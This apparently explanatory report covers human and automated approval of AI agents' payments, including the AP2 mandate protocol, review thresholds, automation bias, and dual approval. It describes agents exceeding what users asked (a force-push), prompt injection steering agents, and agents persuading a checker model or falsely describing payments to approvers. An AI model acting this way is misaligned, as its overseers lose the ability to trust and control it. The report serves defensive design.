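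The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the money. Either kind can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions that many different purchases could meet, such as a maximum price, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase.

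If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs closed mandates for exactly that basket, which puts the agent on the rung of preparing for release. If the user is absent, the agent relies on open mandates the user signed beforehand and signs the closed ones itself when it finds a suitable purchase, which puts it on the rung of executing within limits.

Sample data in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* show how a purchase works when the user is not present. The user wants a pair of limited-edition gold trainers in women's size 9.

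1. The agent drafts open mandates for one pair of that model, from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour.
2. A trusted surface, such as a phone's wallet app, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. The mandates name the agent's own cryptographic key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without that key.
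3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it: one pair, $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket. Each contains a hash of the shop's description, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the description.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates, open and closed, to a credential provider, which might be the user's digital wallet. The provider checks them and issues a token for this payment.
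6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks the token and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

The parties divide the checking as follows:

| Party | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The closed checkout mandate matches the basket that the merchant signed, and the basket meets the conditions in the open mandate |
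| Credential provider, and the card network if it takes part | The payment mandates carry valid signatures, and the payment meets the conditions in the open mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | The token is for this basket and no other |

The trusted surface shows the user the terms and obtains consent, and it must not involve a language model. The other parties may use one, but AP2 requires them to do their checks in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. If a merchant or credential provider can't determine whether a purchase meets a condition, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket.

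AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines conditions that closely match the parts of the factory's limit. They include an amount range, a total budget, how often and how many times the agent may pay, and lists of permitted payees and payment methods. Whoever checks the budget must keep a running total of approved payments. The page defines the amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that mistook one unit for the other would misread the limit by a factor of 100.

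AP2 guards against parallel payments less firmly than a reservation would. After an agent has used an open mandate, it must not present another without a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But this rule binds the shopping agent, which a prompt injection may have taken over. The companies that release the money may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not oblige them to. Protection therefore depends heavily on how the developer guards the agent's key. The documentation suggests having deterministic code verify each closed mandate before signing it, much as Fireblocks applies its rules before signing.

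AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. A retailer could run the shopping agent, the shop and the wallet. The signatures would still show that nobody had altered the records afterwards, but no outside party would have checked the purchase when it happened. Separation of duties is meant to prevent the same conflict among employees.

Many descriptions of AP2 use older names. *Agent Payments Protocol* (Mehrotra, 2025), written for PayPal's developers, describes the first version, which had cart, intent and payment mandates. The user signed a cart mandate for a finished basket, and a closed checkout mandate now serves this purpose. The user signed an intent mandate to approve conditions for later purchases, such as a budget, product categories and timing. Version 0.2 divides those conditions between an open checkout mandate for the goods and an open payment mandate for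 the money.

The term "payment mandate" is confusing because its meaning has broadened. In 2025 it meant a small credential, derived from one of the other two, used to inform card issuers that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. Now it also contains its own spending conditions. One advantage of the new division is privacy, since the shop can check the goods without access to the user's whole budget, and the wallet can check the payment without access to the basket.

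### What a valid mandate cannot show

A valid mandate shows that a purchase met the conditions someone approved, but the purchase may still be a bad one. AP2's documentation describes an attacker who uses prompt injection to steer an agent towards a bad product. The merchant's signature ensures that nobody altered the offer, and the conditions limit the loss. The buyer of the trainers could still pay $199 for a pair that another shop sells for $120. The factory's agent could use approved suppliers and valid signatures and still spend its full $20,000 a week on bearings that nobody needs.

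Some wishes are also hard to turn into conditions. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but it can check closeness only if the agent first translates the phrase into something like "rows 1 to 10", and the user may have had row 3 in mind.

American Express faces the same difficulty. It plans to protect cardholders against charges caused by an AI agent's error, provided the agent has sent it the customer's authenticated instructions. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), claims may fail if those instructions are subjective, and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. This may exclude the customers who most need protection, because they left the most to the agent's judgement. American Express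 also published a framework for capturing instructions in October 2026, but it had no live integrations.

A signature also does not show that the user read the mandate. The agent drafts the mandate, so it may misunderstand the request before any check begins, and a hurried user may approve the error. In one of AP2's two trust models, the agent's provider signs the mandate instead of the user, so merchants rely on the provider's word that the user agreed.

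In a business, a mandate can also carry a valid signature from someone who lacks the authority to sign it. If the factory's buyer, whose limit is $10,000, signs a mandate for $18,400, the supplier's software will not detect the problem. The factory therefore has to build its table of limits into the software its employees use to sign mandates.

Mandates are still useful evidence in a dispute. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need to determine what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A chain of signed mandates and receipts can show both better than a chat transcript can. AP2 does not specify how a bank should use that evidence to decide who pays. For card payments, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo,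 the body responsible for the cards' technical specifications, is drafting a way for the companies involved to see what the consumer authorised.

### How high to set the approval threshold

These mechanisms don't determine whether the factory's cap should be $5,000 or $50,000. A low cap sends many orders to a person for review, which costs money and causes delay, while a high cap lets more errors through. If the factory can estimate a few quantities, it can work out where the costs of review and errors balance.

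Let *a* be the amount of a payment and *p* the chance that it contains an error. If there is an error, the factory loses a share *L* of the amount, because it can often recover some of the money. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × *a*. A reviewer catches an error with probability *d*, so review saves *p* × *L* × *d* × *a* on average. Review costs *c* in staff time and *w* in delay. It therefore pays for itself when

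*p* × *L* × *d* × *a* > *c* + *w*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *L* × *d* gives the threshold:

*a* > (*c* + *w*) / (*p* × *L* × *d*)

Suppose 1% of payments contain an error, an uncaught error costs the factory half the payment, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and review and delay together cost $20. The threshold is then $20 / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6), or about $6,667. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, the threshold rises to $20,000. For the $18,400 pump order, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves $55.20 on average, well above the $20 cost. A reviewer who catches 20% saves $18.40, slightly less than the review costs.

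Worse reviewers should review fewer payments, because a review that rarely catches an error is rarely worth $20. But raising the threshold means that payments between $6,667 and $20,000 go out unchecked, with the same 1% error rate as before. The table compares the choices for a $15,000 payment, including a $1 automatic check that compares the price and bank account with the contract. This check is assumed to catch half of all errors.

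| Control | Cost of control | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| Reviewer who catches 20% | $20 | $60.00 | $80.00 |
| Reviewer who catches 60% | $20 | $30.00 | $50.00 |
| Automatic check that catches 50% | $1 | $37.50 | $38.50 |

The weak reviewer is worse than no control at all, so when review is weak, the factory should look for another control before it raises the threshold. It could give the reviewer better information, which raises *d*; check payments automatically, which lowers *p*; or negotiate better cancellation terms, which lowers *L*. If the automatic check halves the error rate and the remaining errors are no harder to spot, the threshold for the good reviewer doubles to about $13,333. The reviewer then has fewer payments to review and may check each more carefully.

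The threshold is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the threshold for the good reviewer is about $33,333, and if it is 3%, about $2,222. Error rates this low are hard to measure. Even 300 payments in a row without an error are consistent with a rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Catch rates are even harder to measure, because missed errors stay unknown until they turn up elsewhere, and the rate may fall as reviewers have more payments to check.

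Delay can also cost more on larger payments. Suppose a supplier gives a 0.5% discount for immediate payment, and review always takes too long for the factory to get it. In the example with the good reviewer, review saves only 0.3% of the amount on average (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6), so it would cost more than it saves, however large the payment. The factory would do better to speed up the review than to abandon it.

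### Rare losses and deliberate attacks

The formula compares averages, which is reasonable for a company that makes thousands of similar payments and can absorb any single loss. It is unsuitable for a rare loss that the company could not survive. Suppose the factory makes a $2 million payment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an error that would lose all of it. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves $12 on average, less than the $20 cost, so under the formula the payment should not be reviewed. But losing $2 million might close the factory, and paying $20 to make that less likely is worthwhile. A company should therefore decide separately how much it can afford to lose at once, and require review of any payment above that amount, even if the average saving is less than the cost of review.

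The loss can also exceed the amount. A wrong seal that costs $300 might stop a production line that earns $50,000 a day, so one day's stoppage would make *L* about 167. No price threshold would send that order to a person, so the factory needs a rule that covers critical parts by category, whatever their price.

The formula treats the error rate as independent of the amount. That is roughly true of honest mistakes, but fraudsters adjust their invoices to the threshold. One who learns that review starts at $6,667 will send invoices for $6,600. If one in five invoices just under the line is fraudulent and the factory loses everything it pays on them, reviewing a $6,600 invoice saves $792 on average. On those figures, reviewing such invoices would be worthwhile from about $167 upwards.

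Moving the line does not help for long, because the fraudster can find the new one. A running total for each payee helps more, since 20 invoices for $6,600 each add up to $132,000. The factory can also require a person to approve every new payee and every change of bank account, and it can send a random sample of smaller payments for review. Reviewing 5% of them at $20 each costs an average of $1 per payment. If the reviewer catches 60% of the fraudulent invoices in the sample, each fraudulent invoice has a 3% chance of discovery. That is a weak deterrent to sending one invoice, but a fraudster who sends 20 has about a 46% chance of being caught at least once.

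## Approval by one person: what the approver sees and how much one approver can check

The threshold calculation assumed that a good reviewer catches 60% of errors and a weak one 20%. The actual rate depends on what the approver sees, how many requests arrive and how rare errors are.

### One request, step by step

The factory's spare-parts agent wants to order four impellers for $6,200. That is over its $5,000 cap, so the policy engine stops the order and sends a request to the buyer, who may sign for up to $10,000. The buyer's screen might show the following:

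| On the screen | Source |
|---|---|
| Four impellers, $6,200 including tax and delivery | The order, exactly as the supplier would receive it |
| Reason for the hold: $1,200 over the cap | Policy engine |
| Supplier's bank account, unchanged since March | Supplier register |
| Last order: four impellers for $5,520 | Past invoices |
| Stock: five left, two used each month | Storekeeper's records |
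| "Delivery takes six weeks, so order this month" | The agent |

Only the last row is the agent's own argument. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can use a second model to approve or block risky actions, and Anthropic hides the agent's messages from that model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the agent could otherwise talk the checker into a bad decision, and that the checker did worse in tests when it saw the agent's messages and tool results. A company can't hide the agent's argument completely from a human approver, since an order may make no sense without a reason, but it can put the records above the argument.

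The buyer sees that the price has risen by 12%, opens the attached quotation, finds that the supplier has raised its list price, and approves. The software records who approved the order and when, and allows the approval to be used only once. It also stores a hash of the order, as AP2 does with a shop's basket, and checks whatever the agent then tries to send against that hash.

If the agent changes the quantity, the supplier or the bank account after the approval, the hashes no longer match, and the software must treat the new order as unapproved. The buyer can allow for small changes by approving "up to $6,300", which would cover a higher delivery charge. Facts outside the order can change too. If a colleague buys impellers by phone an hour later, the order still matches its hash but the factory no longer needs it. The software should recheck the stock, the supplier register and the running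 total just before it sends the order. The approval should also expire when the quotation does, in this case on Friday.

Vague approvals are a known weakness of Claude Code's checker. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the checker had let through and found that it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes. The checker allowed a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although the user's request had not mentioned one.

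### When nobody answers

An approver may be ill or asleep, so the company has to decide beforehand what happens to an unanswered request. The software can hold it, reject it or let the action proceed.

The software can hold the impeller order until tomorrow because the factory has ten weeks of stock. If the order is still waiting after a day, the software should pass it to the purchasing manager, because a request that is never answered is in effect rejected without anyone deciding to reject it.

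If nobody answers a request to change a supplier's bank account, rejecting it is better. A fraudster who sends one on the eve of a holiday may be hoping that someone will clear the backlog in a hurry, and a genuine supplier will ask again. Claude Code also stops when it can't reach anyone. It asks the user how to proceed after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the process if it is running without a screen on which to ask.

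Letting an action proceed unless someone objects can be right when delay is the greater danger. Suppose an agent sees signs that a thief has taken over a supplier's email account and asks to suspend payments to that supplier. A day's delay does little harm to an honest supplier, but money sent to a thief may never come back. Since the suspension takes effect unless someone objects, the agent has authority to execute it, and the company should grant that authority deliberately. The company should never use this default for an action that an attacker might want, because the attacker could make the request at three in the morning or bury it under hundreds of others.

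### The reviewers' workload

Suppose the factory's parent company runs agents at many plants, and the agents take 2,000 actions a day in total. If the policy engine holds 15% of those actions for approval, reviewers receive 300 requests a day. At four minutes each, the requests take 20 hours to review. A reviewer who can spend six hours a day on requests clears 90, so the company needs four reviewers, who can clear 360 together.

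If the share held doubles to 30%, 600 requests arrive each day and need 40 hours of review, or seven reviewers. With only four, the backlog grows by 240 a day and reaches 1,200 by the end of a five-day week, which is more than three days' work. If unanswered requests lapse at the end of each day, the software rejects 40% of all held requests unread. If they proceed instead, 40% of the held actions go ahead without review, although company policy still requires a person to approve them.

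The reviewers could instead keep up by spending 2.4 minutes on each request. Suppose the original 300 requests contain three errors and the 300 less risky additions contain one. At four minutes per request, reviewers who catch 60% of errors in the original group find 1.8 a day. If the faster pace lowers their catch rate to 40%, they find 1.6 of the four. The company would hold twice as many actions and catch fewer errors. These catch rates are invented, but a company that lowers its approval threshold without hiring reviewers is assuming that its own catch rate would fall less.

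### How people answer permission prompts

The largest body of evidence on approvals comes from Claude Code, which for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's account of how it built the checker, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval.

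A high rate of agreement does not by itself show that an approver is careless, just as it does not for loan officers who nearly always follow a credit score. People's responses to the plans suggest that they push back when they have something substantial to consider, though a user may reject a plan simply to get a different one.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 people to do coding work and replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated checker, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked six that it allowed, so adding their review to the checker's would have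 raised the total only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk and may have cared less than an engineer would about a company's database. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. The post does not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so it can't show whether the checker also did better on that measure. Even so, 13.6% is so low that careful engineers could do several times better and still miss many dangerous commands.

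Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

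Experienced users therefore seem to watch and intervene instead of approving each step. In text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic attributes the shift to growing trust but cautions that the default settings may explain part of it, since users who wanted more independence had to switch the prompts off. Watching works well for code, where a programmer can often undo a bad step, but less well for payments, where the money may be gone before the watcher objects.

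### Wrong advice and rare errors

Approvers also have to resist accepting a recommendation just because it looks right. The tendency to accept a machine's recommendations without checking them enough is called automation bias, and several recent studies have measured it in doctors who use language models.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice that half of them received on three cases. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the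 whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. About 70% of both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Attaching evidence to a wrong recommendation can make it more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These are few cases, and the sources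 weren't randomly assigned, so physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been readier to see support in its sources. Still, the buyer who opens the impeller quotation should check that it contains the price on the screen, because seeing a quotation attached is reassuring even if it doesn't support that price.

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it in an earlier study with a simulated AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested ratings, some of them wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

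Errors were frequent in these experiments. In the Pakistani trial, half of the advice in the flawed group was wrong, whereas a buyer may see one bad order in a hundred. Research on visual search suggests that people are worse at detecting rare targets. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this in the laboratory, and *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested it in a hospital. Over nine months, the hospital researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, readers missed 30% of the cancers in the normal workload and 12% in the later session.

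How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a buyer who finds a wrong price every week might miss a changed bank account that comes up once a year.

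Checking an order against records differs from searching an image, so the percentages won't carry over, but the direction of the effect probably will. That would be a problem as agents improve, because their errors become rarer and approvers have less reason to expect one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical consultations, makes the related point that accurate models can increase the risk that people accept errors without noticing them.

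### Whether to remove the prompts

Some argue that frequent prompts train people to approve out of habit, leaving companies to rely on a check that hardly exists. Anthropic takes this view of routine commands, and its test with the planted commands supports it. Others reply that a prompt may be the only safeguard against an agent's mistake, and that habitual clicking is a reason to improve the prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, also thinks the claim that nobody reviews anything oversimplifies the data.

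Anthropic's own engineers supply some of the best evidence for keeping human review. They collected 52 real cases where Claude Code went further than its user wanted, and the checker let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. The engineers concede that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August post still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

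Both sides can be right, because they have different approvers in mind. A checker that stops 83% or 89% of dangerous actions is far better than the paid testers but may be worse than a careful engineer with ten requests a day. What replaces the prompt also matters, as it did with the weak reviewer in the threshold example.

Anthropic's results therefore give a company little reason to stop asking people about payments. A command that deletes a database often looks dangerous from its text alone, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other until someone compares it with the supplier register. An automatic check like the one in the threshold example can make that comparison and leave the clerk to consider questions the records can't answer, such as whether the factory needs the impellers. Routine steps that anyone can undo probably don't need a prompt. The case for asking a person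 is much stronger at a commit point, if that person has time to look.

### Making one approver more reliable

The most direct remedy is to send the approver fewer requests, but filtering also lets more dangerous actions through. Claude Code's checker works in two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The second checks whatever the first stopped more carefully, which cuts that figure to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. For a company with 2,000 harmless actions a day, the second stage would cut needless requests from 170, or more than 11 hours of review, to eight, or about half an hour. If the company instead sent everything the first stage stopped to a person, that person would have to catch about 89% of the dangerous actions they were sent to do as well as the full checker does alone.

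Better-chosen requests also show the approver where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't show which cue helped. A green light on a wrong answer could also do harm, as a supporting citation did in the dermatology study.

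Making approvers wait before they can click approve may not help them catch rare bad requests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets, and slowing people down did not help. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback did, but they also increased false alarms.

Planted test errors build on that result. Airport software already projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, notifies the screener afterwards, and triggers retraining if the screener's monthly results are poor. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve detection. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real trials, 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials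 that all had a T, with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the real trials and raised no more false alarms. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones, so a buyer whose planted errors are all wrong account numbers may get no better at noticing inflated prices.

Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five real trials. At that rate, a company with 300 requests a day would need 60 fake ones, which would add four hours of review. Five fake requests a day would add only 20 minutes. They may not make reviewers more attentive, but they provide 100 tests in 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 60 of those, their catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%, and the company can use the measured rate in its threshold calculation. The software must discard a fake request even when a reviewer approves it.

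There is only weak evidence that making reviewers decide before they see the recommendation protects against automation bias. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders with 70 clinicians. Those who diagnosed first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better. The AI was usually right, so following it tended to raise scores, and the trial provides little evidence about how well people resist bad advice. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong.

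A person's first answer can also influence the AI's. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list of diagnoses included all of the clinician's initial ones 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had answered first. An approver who wants an independent comparison should therefore not show the agent their own first answer. In purchasing, for example, a clerk could work out the amount due from the order and the storekeeper's receipt before looking at the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it suits a few large payments better than 300 daily requests.

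Sampling after the fact doesn't add to the approval queue, because reviewers look at actions that have already taken effect. It can't bring back a payment, but it can find an error that an agent keeps repeating. Suppose an agent misreads one supplier's invoices ten times a day, and none is large enough for the policy engine to hold. If reviewers check a random 5% of the 1,700 actions that weren't held, they have 85 to read, which takes nearly six hours. With a catch rate of 60%, they have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the misread invoices within five days, by which time the agent will have made the mistake 50 times.

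## Dual approval: when a second approver adds protection

Dual approval requires two separate parties to authorise an action before it takes effect. It is an obvious remedy when one approver misses too many errors. The second approver helps only by catching errors the first missed, so its value depends on whether the two tend to miss the same errors.

### Four forms and the threats they address

The factory could set up dual approval in several ways. It could keep its maker-checker arrangement, with either a clerk or an agent as the maker. It could send the finished order to two managers of equal rank and require both to approve it. It could give five directors a signing key each and release the money once any three have signed (an m-of-n rule). Or it could have a manager and a second AI model both review what the first model proposes.

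| Form | Honest error | Dishonest employee | Stolen credential | Manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, then checker | Helps if the checker uses separate records | The maker needs the checker's help | A thief with the maker's login can't release money | A human checker can refuse the agent's order |
| Two equal approvers | Helps if each examines the order alone | Both must take part | The thief needs both logins | Helps unless both rely on the agent's summary |
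| Any three of five key holders | Helps little if signers trust each other's checks | Three must take part | The thief needs three keys | Helps if signers see the real transaction |
| A person plus a second model | Helps if the model makes comparisons that the person skips | A model takes no bribes, but an employee may edit its instructions | A thief with the person's login must still get past the model | One planted instruction may fool both models |

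The three-of-five rule mainly protects against theft and loss of keys. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any given key in a year, independently of the others. The money is then at risk in one year out of 50 if a single key controls it, but in about one out of 13,000 if three of five keys are needed. The company can also still pay its bills after losing two of the five keys.

The same rule is weaker against mistakes. If all five directors review a bad payment and each independently has a 20% chance of missing the problem, at least three will approve it 5.8% of the time. If only three directors reviewed it and all had to agree, the figure would be 0.8%, because a single refusal would stop the payment. Under the five-director rule, two refusals don't stop a payment that the other three have signed. A company that cares about errors should let any refusal hold the payment until someone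 has looked into the reason.

### The arithmetic of two approvers

Let *m₁* and *m₂* be the rates at which two approvers miss errors. The chance that both miss the same error is

*m₁m₂* + *ρ* × √(*m₁*(1 − *m₁*) × *m₂*(1 − *m₂*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. To see where this comes from, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The chance that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The covariance is *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and a score that equals 1 with probability *m* has a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

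If both approvers miss 20% of errors, the results are as follows:

| *ρ* | Both miss | Share of the first approver's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Two approvers' misses can be correlated even if they never confer, because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose four-fifths of errors are easy and each approver misses 5% of them, while the rest are hard and each misses 80%. Each approver still misses 20% of all errors, but both miss the same 13%, so *ρ* is about 0.56.

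Two approvers with different specialties can catch more errors together than two whose misses are independent. Suppose half of all errors concern prices and half concern bank accounts. One approver misses 5% of the price errors and 35% of the account errors, and the other does the reverse. Each again misses 20% overall, but only 1.75% of errors get past both.

The correlation between reviewers' misses also affects when a second approval is worth paying for. In the earlier threshold example, a reviewer who caught 60% of errors at a cost of $20 was worthwhile for payments above $6,667. Adding a second, equally good reviewer is worthwhile above $16,667 if their misses are independent, and above $33,333 if the correlation is 0.5.

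These calculations treat the miss rates as fixed, but people may check less carefully when they know a colleague is also checking. If adding a second approver raises each one's miss rate from 20% to 45%, the pair will miss about 20% even if their misses are independent, which is no better than one approver working alone.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders by mistake after three people had approved the payment. The cosmetics company Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. According to Midpage's *In re Citibank August 11* (2022), a summary of the later appeal, the bank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest on 11 August. It also wired the whole outstanding principal, about $894 million.

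Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan described the error in his February 2021 opinion. To pay this interest, staff had to enter the transaction in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, as if Revlon were repaying the loan, and direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. Directing it there required changing three fields, labelled principal, front and fund. The maker, who worked for a contractor in India, changed only the first. A colleague checked the entry, and a senior Citibank employee in Delaware approved it. All three people believed that changing the first field was enough, although the bank's manual listed all three fields.

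Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning gave nobody a clear reason to stop.

If three approvers each missed 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors would get past all of them. Here, the approvers' misses were almost perfectly correlated because they shared a false belief about the software. A fourth approver with the same belief would also have approved the payment. A screen showing the total about to leave the bank would probably have helped more, since that total was over a hundred times what they intended to send.

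Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. It recovered about $385 million, but Furman ruled that other lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court ruled for the bank in September 2022, almost a year after hearing arguments, as Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) recounts. Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's running case record, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

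### What Bybit's signers saw

Citibank's approvers misunderstood an accurate screen, but the signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, were looking at a false one. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) dates the theft to about 21 February 2025. Bybit required several people to sign before funds could leave its offline wallet. The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet, but their signatures gave the thieves control of the offline wallet.

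The thieves had tampered with the signing software, which was supplied by an outside company, Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia that traced the tampering to a Safe developer's computer. Safe's own investigation also found that the attackers had altered the user interface but left the program governing the wallet intact, according to Ledger Insights' *Bybit crypto hack*.

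Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same interface. Another signer using it would have seen the same false transaction. The signatures were genuine, so checking that the signed transaction matched the one sent would have found nothing wrong.

The signers also kept their keys on hardware devices. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, a security specialist says the signers approved without verifying the full details on those devices. Such a device gives an approver an independent view only if it shows the transaction in a form a person can understand.

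The factory's two approvers therefore shouldn't both rely on the purchasing software. The second could open the payment in the bank's own app, which shows the amount and account number the bank received, and compare them with the supplier register. An attacker would then have to alter the purchasing software and either the bank's app or the register. The agent should not be able to write to the second approver's screen, because a manipulated agent could otherwise describe its payment falsely to both approvers.

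### Pairs of people

Separation of duties rests on the assumption that a dishonest employee will struggle to find a partner. In laboratory experiments, pairs have often cheated together when both could profit. Weisel and Shalvi, in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), had one person roll a die in private and report the number. A partner saw the report, then rolled another die in private and reported the result. Both earned money if their reports matched. Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time, but participants reported matches about 82% of the time.

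Schikora's *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011) tested dual approval in a bribery game. Corrupt behaviour increased when two people made the official's decision together. The results suggest that a second approver offers little protection against fraud if both approvers share the proceeds. They don't show that dual approval makes companies more corrupt, because the stakes in such games are small and nobody risks prison. A company can make collusion less likely by choosing a second approver from another department, whose bonus doesn't depend on the deal, and by changing who approves together.

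Sharing a decision may also weaken each person's sense of responsibility. In an experiment reported in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), about a quarter of people who decided alone took slightly more money for themselves and left a stranger with much less. When two people decided together and either could prevent this unfair split, about two-thirds chose the unfair split. An approver who can veto a payment has the same excuse, because the other approver could have vetoed it too.

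Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested this in a randomised trial with simulated patients and planted errors. Every pair of nurses noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of nurses checking alone. For a wrong dose, 33% of pairs and 9% of single nurses noticed the error. The trial was small, so both differences are very uncertain.

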